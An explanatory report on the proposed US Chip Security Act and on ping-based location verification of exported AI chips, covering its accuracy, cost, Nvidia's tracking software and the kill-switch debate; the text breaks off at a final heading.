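# Chip location verification as an alternative to stricter licensing of transshipment countries

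## What would the Chip Security Act require, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Chip location verification is any method of checking that an exported chip is where its seller or owner says it is. Interest in it grew out of US export controls on the processors that train and run large AI models, many of them designed by Nvidia. The controls bar the best of these chips from China, yet some arrive there through buyers in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The US could require a license for sales to those countries as well, but this would burden honest buyers along with smugglers. Alternatively, it could have each chip's location checked after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks a condition of export. As of December 5, 2026, it was not law, although congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual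 defense act.

### How a restricted chip reaches China

An export license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, for a particular sale or transfer. An exporter first works out the product's Export Control Classification Number, a code that groups goods by type and technical performance. The most capable AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. The code, destination, buyer and intended use together determine whether the sale needs a license. If a license is needed, the exporter applies to BIS, naming the goods, where they are going and who will use them, and BIS approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. If no license is needed, the exporter may ship without asking BIS, so long as it does not know the goods are bound for a forbidden user.

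For AI chips the destination long settled most cases. A sale to China needed a license. A sale to a company in Malaysia generally did not, unless the company had its headquarters in China or another restricted country, so no official looked at the buyer beforehand. (A license requirement for five countries took effect only on November 19, 2026.)

US export rules still apply to a chip after it has been exported. Sending it on to another foreign country is a "reexport", and giving it to a new user in the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either may need its own license. The smuggler therefore breaks the law at a later step, which the original seller doesn't see. For example, a shell company with an address but no real business orders servers for a data center it claims to run in Malaysia. The seller ships them there, and someone then sends them on to China. Export officials use the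 term "diversion" for moving a chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the House bill's sponsor, attributes the diversion to "smuggling networks and front companies".

Nvidia no longer disputes that smugglers are bringing computers with its chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged this at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The scale is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS had to infer this range from indirect evidence because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The top of the range is more than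 ten times the bottom, so the estimate supports the claim that smuggling is substantial better than it supports any forecast of how much a given remedy would stop.

It also describes the market under older rules. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, as Chow (2026) noted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the US government approves sales case by case.

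The most prominent recent prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026 a grand jury indicted one of its co-founders for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The case involves about $2.5 billion of servers, though an indictment doesn't prove the diversion or the sum. If prosecutors prove the diversion, the controls will have failed on the seller's side as well as the buyer's, which matters for any rule that relies on companies to vouch for their own chips.

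### What the 2025 bills would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, on May 8, 2025. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week later. The official House record, *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists seven other original sponsors, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist. The two bills are nearly identical, but the copy of the House bill in the online AI legislation archive AGORA, *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), lacks the Senate bill's instruction that the Commerce Secretary work with the Defense Secretary on later studies.

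The central provision of the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips. These are the chips and computers under the two classification numbers above, related ".z" entries for other products that contain controlled chips, and any successor categories. A covered chip would need a working verification mechanism before anyone could export it, reexport it or transfer it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would therefore come under the rule only when they next changed hands or crossed a border, and a smuggler is unlikely to comply then.

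The bill does not name a technique. The mechanism may be software, firmware (the low-level software that runs a device), hardware or a physical safeguard, provided that it verifies location using methods "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Commerce could therefore require only what already worked, which gives the argument over feasibility legal weight. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster has since said that Nvidia representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for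 comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but he worked with the company on the technical questions and is a cosponsor of the bill.

Exporters would also have a duty to report. Anyone holding a license or other authorization would have to tell BIS promptly on obtaining credible information that a chip

- was somewhere other than the location in the application,
- had gone to a different user, or
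- had undergone tampering, including attempts to disable or fool the location check.

This wording fits licensed sales better than the Malaysian example above. An exporter that needed no license filed no application, so there is no stated location to compare with the chip's actual location.

The bill would also let Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips itself. It would permit, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it.

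The act sets a longer schedule for stronger measures. Within a year, Commerce would study additional measures for chips, including protection against tampering, ways of checking what kind of work a chip is doing, and ways of altering the functions of illegally acquired chips. It would have to estimate each measure's cost, any new security weaknesses it might introduce, and what it would cost a smuggler to defeat it at scale. Within two more years, Commerce would have to require any measures it found appropriate. According to the Office of Sen. Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025), the longer schedule allows for the years chip designers need to develop a new generation.

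The bill's sponsors also had country rules in mind. In its nonbinding opening statement of policy, they express the hope that chip security will allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Starting two years after enactment, Commerce would report annually for three years on new security mechanisms and include any recommendations for easing country restrictions on chips that have them. No provision relaxes a license requirement, so a country would benefit from tracking only if Commerce later chose to change its rules.

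### How the text changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated July 15, 2025, extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one. The earlier wording calls for something on the chip itself, whereas in-person inspections can help secure a chip that has no tracking function.

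Later drafts kept both changes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026, and in June Huizenga proposed adding a similar text to the House defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Bills as introduced, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's proposed defense bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
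| First mechanisms due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What they must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Same as March 2026 |
| Accepted methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits or inventories, pings, and other options | On-site audits or inventories, company statements, pings, or another method that Commerce finds reliable |
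| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them within 180 days | The final rule, due in a year, must require them | The final rule may require them |
| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must then require any it finds appropriate within two more | Study within two years; Commerce may then require them within two more | Same as March 2026 |

The second row may matter more than the deadline. The original bills required a mechanism that verified where a chip was. The later drafts require it to show only that the chip has not gone to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce designates. A server moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission could pass. The narrower test is also easier to meet, because ruling out China takes less precision than confirming a street address.

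Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies, according to the risk of diversion. Pings, in which a chip answers a timed message from a trusted server, are the only listed method that must involve the chip itself. Inspections and inventories take place at the user's approved site. Company statements, which the draft calls attestations, are periodic assurances that all the chips are accounted for. An American company or its subsidiary could give them only if it kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. This condition suits a US cloud company that runs its own data center abroad. A manufacturer that has sold its servers could not meet it, which offers some protection against the kind of scheme alleged in the Super Micro case. Commerce could also accept statements from other entities it considers reliable,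 but the draft does not state the same conditions for them.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Act calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so a dishonest user could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but this objection doesn't depend on it. If inspectors know only how many servers should be present, an owner who knows the date of the visit could also borrow servers to replace missing ones. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, compared with three under the original schedule.

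The June amendment is also looser than the committee text in other ways. It ties the requirement to Commerce's recommendations in a report due 210 days after enactment, whereas the committee had asked for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Draft regulations would follow at 270 days and a final rule at one year. Commerce could waive any of the requirements if it found that they put American chips at an undue disadvantage against foreign ones, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export powers could not solve the problem. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. The amendment covers only data center products, excludes ordinary central processors and network switches, and does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware.

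### Progress through Congress

The Senate bill had gained ten cosponsors by the end of February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* page. They were six Republicans and four Democrats, ranging from Josh Hawley to Elizabeth Warren. The House bill advanced first, when the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Huizenga's office reported a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but neither account suggests organized opposition on the committee. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited the administration's technical assistance and feedback from industry. That input may explain some of the bill's softer wording.

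Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to their version, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report on Sen. Jim Banks's website. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Democrats blocked the start of debate on the Senate defense bill over the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported, while the Senate's remained stalled.

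Prospects for passage improved in November after news that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The remaining obstacle was Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, which has charge of Cotton's bill. On December 3 he backed the three measures for the first time, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Scott's approval as the last one the package needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it.

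Warren summed up the tracking bill by saying that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." The known drafts would not guarantee that, since Commerce could accept an inspection or a company statement instead. Faisal describes the version going into the defense act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it still allows a choice of methods. The agreed text was due within days of Scott's endorsement. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it. If he signed it in December 2026, a one-year deadline would put the first compulsory checks in December 2027.

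## How can a chip's location be checked, and how reliable is the answer?

Ping-based verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip answers a server's message quickly enough, it must be close to that server. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares pings with other methods. It recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads, but warns of "significant shortcomings" that it says others have neglected.

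### How a ping works

The chip first has to prove which chip it is through attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and state. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the silicon of each Blackwell chip during manufacture, and neither software nor the host computer can access it. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the chip should be able to produce one.

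A signature shows nothing about where the chip was when it signed. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on secure cloud computing, makes this point about standard attestation in general. A ping adds the timing:

1. A trusted "landmark" server, at a known location, sends the chip a random number (the challenge) and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key. The number is new each time, so the chip cannot have prepared its answer in advance.
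3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
4. The server repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time. Other landmarks do the same.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated technical outline, gives some practical details. Firewalls normally block messages of this kind, so the chip's owner has to let them through. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which handle network traffic poorly, so an ordinary processor in the same machine would pass along the signed replies. Each landmark would typically take about 20 measurements and use the fastest reply, because congestion has distorted it least.

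### From delay to distance

Let *t* be the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and *v* the speed of the signal. The signal has to cover the distance *d* between server and chip twice, so

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a correctly signed reply from a chip after 1 ms. The chip is then within 100 km, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The 5,200 km round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 26 ms in fiber, and more than 17 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

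A chip shown to be within 100 km of a server in Singapore could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia. Timing replies to servers in other places narrows the area. If a server in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 315 km from Singapore, gets a reply from the same chip in 2.5 ms, the chip is also within 250 km of Kuala Lumpur. The area within both distances is mainly in the Malaysian state of Johor and excludes Singapore.

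A ping can prove that a chip is near Singapore, but not that it is in China. Nobody can make a reply arrive sooner than the signal can cover the distance, so a fast reply shows that the chip is close to the landmark. A slow reply is much less informative, because congestion, indirect routes and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay, and the owner can add more. Signing for 5 ms, for example, would make the chip look up to 500 km farther away. A reply after 30 ms might come from Shenzhen, or from a data center next door to the landmark with a bad connection.

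Honest owners therefore need a landmark close enough to give them a fast reply, or they can't clear themselves of suspicion, and officials have to treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate. The technical outline suggests comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings persist. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that a deliberately slowed chip would appear to have an unusually large range of possible locations, which might alert regulators.

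### How accurate pings are

CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times. A signal takes only about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back. This accuracy is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which are more than 1,000 km apart, but not to reliably distinguish two data centers in the same city, or Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. This limit would matter little under the later drafts of the Chip Security Act, which cover only diversion to countries such as China.

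Supporters of the bill give more modest figures. The Center for AI Safety says pings locate a chip within about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Chip Security Act*, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles and calls this enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That claim is too strong, because half of the estimates would be off by more than about 60 miles, and Singapore is only about 30 miles across.

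The technical outline cites two earlier network trials with similar results. A 2022 trial in Europe was accurate to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 trial in the US did about as well with 450. Both trials located ordinary computers on well-connected networks, and the outline says accuracy in the countries where chips may go "requires empirical validation".

Some of these systems also estimate distance more tightly than the formula above. Landmarks ping each other over known distances to measure how far a message usually travels in a given time. The method that the outline favors uses a curve that about 95% of these observations fall below. The resulting estimate is more useful than the physical limit, but it can occasionally exclude the chip's true location, which the physical limit can't do if the clocks and server locations are right.

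Only one trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published location errors for AI chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested whether GPUs rented from cloud companies were where the companies said. It timed the replies using RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world.

| Machine | Landmarks that replied | Result | False locations ruled out |
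|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 169, one of them discarded | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia V100 (an older chip) | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| Earlier run, claimed site in Sofia | 30 of 48 | Somewhere within 3,168 km of the nearest useful landmark | Most, but not Reykjavik |

The difference comes mostly from how close the landmarks were. The nearest one to the B200 received a reply in 0.79 ms, which means the chip was within 79 km. The nearest useful landmark to the V100 could only place that chip within 298 km. The discarded device had reported an impossibly fast reply, probably because its registered location was wrong. A single false landmark can spoil the calculation, so whoever runs the system has to verify the landmarks' locations too.

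The trial supports the claim that pings can tell countries apart, at least where landmarks are dense. But Alpay and Alpay tested only a handful of machines, and they measured error against the cloud companies' own claims about where their sites are. They also timed network replies from the host computer rather than replies signed by the GPU, so the results don't include the signing delay or tie the timing to a particular GPU.

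A separate demonstration used Nvidia's H100, a chip from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell, with landmarks on servers rented from Google. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it as successful but gives no measured error. The demonstration shows that the method can run on an existing chip, but not how often it gives the right answer.

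### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a tool for monitoring data centers, and is now making it compulsory for some foreign customers. An operator installs a program, called the agent, on each machine that contains GPUs. The agent sends data on power use, temperature, errors and utilization to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can view the whole fleet on a dashboard. Nvidia says the agent can only read this information and cannot change the machine's settings, and has published the agent's source code so that customers can check.

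Attestation is a separate function. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs. A second Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means the GPU is genuine and nobody has tampered with its configuration.

The system locates GPUs using server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) add in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delays. Nvidia's introduction to the product doesn't explain the location method or its accuracy. It also doesn't make clear whether the GPU signs the timed reply, as in the steps above, or whether attestation and timing are separate checks. This matters because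 timing alone locates only the computer that replied.

The software monitors Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but supports attestation only on the last two. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, reports that Blackwell has stronger attestation features than its predecessors. Yet Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process for a single Blackwell GPU as for a single Hopper one. Nvidia therefore seems to have left out Hopper attestation at least partly by choice. This leaves a large gap, because most chips smuggled to China in 2024 must have been Hopper or older.

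Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. This shows that the agent works at a considerable scale. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia didn't say how many chips it has sold, so the share it monitors can't be calculated. The figure is small compared with the "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs that Nvidia says it operates in its own cloud service. It is also smaller than an estimate cited by Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's figure also doesn't separate out the GPUs that are outside the US or those that can attest. Customers have so far chosen whether to join, so smuggled chips are unlikely to be among those monitored.

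### Chips that pings miss

A chip can respond to a ping only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that pings therefore reveal little during shipping and storage. This is a serious weakness because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer. A chip that never responds can still raise suspicion, but only if someone keeps a register of the chips that should be responding. CSET wants a single body to know each chip's intended location and to remain responsible for checking that location even after a resale.

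The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a firmware update could make it possible to locate Nvidia chips that are already abroad. This could work in principle, at least for chips with suitable keys, but the owner would have to install the update, and the owner of a smuggled chip has a strong reason not to.

The method also depends on the signing key remaining secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by tiny differences in its hardware instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay also reported 100% accuracy using timing patterns, but they were comparing two different Nvidia products. A real system would have to tell apart chips of the same model, which is harder. A 2026 review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,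 describes software-based pings as feasible in the near term but strongly tamper-resistant hardware as still needing research.

### Inspections, records and satellites

| Method | Cost | Coverage | What officials have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | Low per chip once the servers are running | Connected chips that can attest, as often as needed | The chip's key and the landmark servers |
| On-site inspections | High, because each visit takes staff and travel | A sample of sites, including chips that are old or switched off | The inspectors, and the list of chips that should be there |
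| Inventory records | Low | Any chip that the company lists | The company that keeps the records |
| Satellite positioning | An antenna at each site | Sites with a working antenna | That the satellite signal is genuine |

Published estimates of the cost of pings differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The technical outline of the same name builds on this study. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same study, put the firmware alone at up to $1 million and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks, based on 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. The top figure is 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, but it excludes the cost of the investigators who would have to follow up the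 alerts. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

CSET also compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The result evidently holds under a wide range of assumptions, but nobody has run either method on a large enough scale to test it in practice. Feldgoise also said that location checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

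Inspectors see the equipment in person, so they can count chips that are too old to attest or that have no network connection. But inspections can also fail. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants presented non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the machines run, and suggest attestation by a powered-on chip as stronger proof than a serial number.

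They also propose a cheaper alternative to visits, in which an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The burden might be small, since data centers already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, but CSET found that mail-in inspections fell short on security. Of the methods CSET reviewed, only pings and physical inspections met its four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

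Inventory records and satellite positioning failed the same test. Inspectors can use records to learn what to look for, but the records are only as reliable as the company that writes them. Most exporters don't have to keep inventory logs for BIS, but data centers with a special preapproved status must keep them and report twice a year.

Satellite positioning can be accurate to within a few meters, far better than pings. But the signals often can't get through data center walls, and AI Frontiers notes that they are not secure enough against falsification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that owners would probably have to install antennas. According to the technical outline, authenticated signals, such as those of Europe's Galileo system, could have a narrower use at sites near a restricted country's border, where an error of 100 km could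 put a chip on the wrong side.

Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would give the same result in either case. To tell the two apart, officials would need to know how much computing power the cloud company supplies to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of this allocation, but no export control system uses them yet.

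## Does location verification amount to a backdoor or a kill switch?

A ping reports roughly where a chip is. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden or reserved way into a device that bypasses its owner's control. A chip can answer pings without having either. But a law that starts by requiring pings could later lead to stronger controls, and the drafts of the Chip Security Act rule this out less firmly than some supporters claim.

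### The case for tracking

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The agency therefore has little information for choosing which buyers to investigate, and it can't investigate them all because its resources are what Transformer calls "extremely constrained". Burga writes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that this weak oversight leaves BIS little alternative to restricting sales to dozens of countries.

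Even knowing only which country a chip is in would help. Suppose 100 data centers in Malaysia have bought restricted chips, and three of them have secretly sent theirs to China. If inspectors can visit only 10 sites and pick them at random, they have about a 27% chance of reaching at least one of the three. Now suppose all 100 sites have to answer pings. The three can't produce a fast reply from Malaysia, and if perhaps five honest sites also fail because of bad connections, the inspectors can visit all eight.

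The Foundation for American Innovation argues that pings would deter large smuggling operations most, because a big data center in China would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. It also supports a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines collected. Informants could report chips that never answer a ping, such as those still in a warehouse.

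*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper, sets out a plan against smuggling. Tim Fist also directs emerging technology policy at IFP, and Erich Grunewald works at IAPS, which produced the low estimates of what pings cost. The three organizations' work on smuggling therefore comes partly from the same few people. The CSET report, which is more cautious but also finds tracking useful, has different authors.

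Some other backers could profit from the bill. GeoComply, which sells location checks to betting and streaming companies, promotes location verification for chips in a joint report with the American Security Fund. In June 2026 six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter supporting the bill, according to an NBC News story excerpted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They said it would make American chip companies more competitive. Chip companies have the opposite interest, because they earn money on a chip wherever it ends up. Neither group's claims about cost and competitiveness are convincing without independent evidence.

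### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made the company's public case in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in control creates a single point of failure. Security engineers normally use several layers of protection so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. A control that can disable every chip defeats this approach because an attacker could capture it and use it. Reber's examples of systems that depend on Nvidia's processors include medical scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars.

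Most of those examples have little to do with the current drafts, which cover only products for data centers. The principle still applies, because data centers also run services that hospitals and banks need.

Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It let the government hold keys to people's encrypted communications. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it because it gave the government access. Nvidia fears a similar loss of trust among foreign buyers.

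China had already raised the subject in July 2025. After the US lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were concerned about "tracking and positioning". Nvidia published Reber's post in English and Chinese, so it was answering Beijing as well as American lawmakers. The summons shows that a tracking proposal can cause Nvidia trouble before it becomes law, but it is weaker evidence about buyers in countries such as Malaysia, whose governments aren't the target of the controls.

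### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

Geofencing is the closest link between location verification and a kill switch. A geofenced chip works only inside a permitted area, so it needs both a location check and a mechanism that stops it from working elsewhere. The table describes typical designs, whose differences are clearest when something goes wrong.

| | What the chip does | If the control server fails | What an attacker who captured the server could do |
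|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | Signs a random number and sends it back | The chip keeps working, but nobody can confirm its location | See approximate locations, or record false ones |
| Geofence | Works only while it has recent proof of a permitted location | The chip may stop when the proof expires | Withhold the proof and stop honest owners' chips |
| Kill switch | Stops when it receives a valid command | The chip keeps working | Send the command to many chips at once |

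Nvidia's argument about a single point of failure is strong against the second and third designs. A false ping record could still trigger an investigation of an honest buyer, but it couldn't shut down a hospital's computers.

The Clipper Chip is also a poor comparison for location pings. The key used in a ping proves a chip's identity and doesn't decrypt anything, and a thief who stole the server's records wouldn't get the key.

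Pings carry some security risk because the software that answers them could have a bug and the owner has to let the messages through the firewall. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the required mechanisms could weaken security. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that pings can use the channels that already carry attestation data and would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That claim doesn't cover software vulnerabilities, though Nvidia's existing monitoring tools carry the same kind of risk. For air-gapped data centers, which have no outside network connection, the later drafts allow inspections instead.

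The two sides also disagree about consent. Reber wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The Center for AI Safety quotes this sentence in defense of pings but leaves out the word "optional", which wouldn't apply under a legal mandate.

A smuggler can switch off verification software that the owner controls, but software that the owner can't switch off is more like the built-in control that Nvidia objects to. A well-designed system could avoid this problem by letting the owner refuse a location check while making a false response very hard to produce. The chip would keep running after a refusal, and the penalty would come from investigators or from a supplier that stopped selling to the owner.

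### The kill-switch clause

The bill that Huizenga introduced in May 2025 had no clause about kill switches, but it would have required Commerce to study measures including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and to mandate any it found appropriate. When opponents accused the bill of calling for kill switches, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote in July 2025 that it did "nothing of the kind". This was true of the first location requirement, but Commerce could later have been obliged to mandate a kill switch. Nvidia's August 2025 warning therefore had some basis in the bill's text at the time.

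Later drafts reduced the risk. The defense bill amendment that Huizenga proposed in June 2026 drops the instruction to study changes to a chip's functionality. It also includes a rule of construction, a clause on how courts and officials should read the rest. Under this rule, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, listed a rule of construction in the House committee's version as well.

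The Center for AI Safety says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June wording is weaker. The rule applies to the whole section, including the stronger mechanisms that Commerce could require a few years later, but it limits only what the section *directs* Commerce to do. Those mechanisms are optional, since Commerce "may" require any that it considers appropriate. Its list for study includes "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use.

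A future Commerce Secretary could therefore argue that the act allows a geofence without ordering one. Chip companies could answer that Congress named kill switches and geofences to keep them out. They could also cite the instruction that Commerce prioritize reducing cybersecurity and confidentiality risks when it develops the stronger mechanisms. The text doesn't settle the dispute, though changing "direct" to "direct or authorize" would make it much clearer, at least for powers under this section. Another clause in the U.S. House amendment leaves Commerce's other export control powers untouched, so Commerce might still try to make a kill switch or geofence a condition of a license. The final defense bill may use different wording.

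Some lawmakers want chips that won't run without a license. Before the Chip Security Act appeared, Foster planned a bill that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported. According to Newsroom America, he now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect. Congress would have to pass that bill separately, but Nvidia has reason to expect proposals that go beyond tracking.

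### What a ping reveals, and who holds the data

A ping reveals which chip replied, when, and roughly where it was, but nothing about the models the chip is training or the data it is processing. A long record of pings would be more sensitive, because it could show how many chips a company has, how fast it is expanding and when it moves equipment. Nvidia's monitoring tools already collect data that may be more revealing. For example, the Center for AI Safety notes that power use can indicate when a company is training a model.

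The Center for AI Safety also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Commerce could instead keep its own register. Under the June amendment, Commerce could demand the information for that register from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding exported chips. The 2025 congressional bill would have let Commerce demand it only from companies with a license or other export authorization.

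Rehman, who criticized the bill's deadlines, argues that the register should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with verifying a future treaty. The register would also show the US government where other countries' AI data centers are. A foreign government might object to that more than to the pings. The amendment partly accounts for this by requiring Commerce to explain how its regulations would work in countries with data privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders.

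CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the ping servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has such a conflict when it checks its own customers, because reporting diversion could embarrass it and reduce its sales. Foreign buyers might also prefer a third party to a government agency, although BIS could still demand the data under the amendment.

### Feasibility and lost sales

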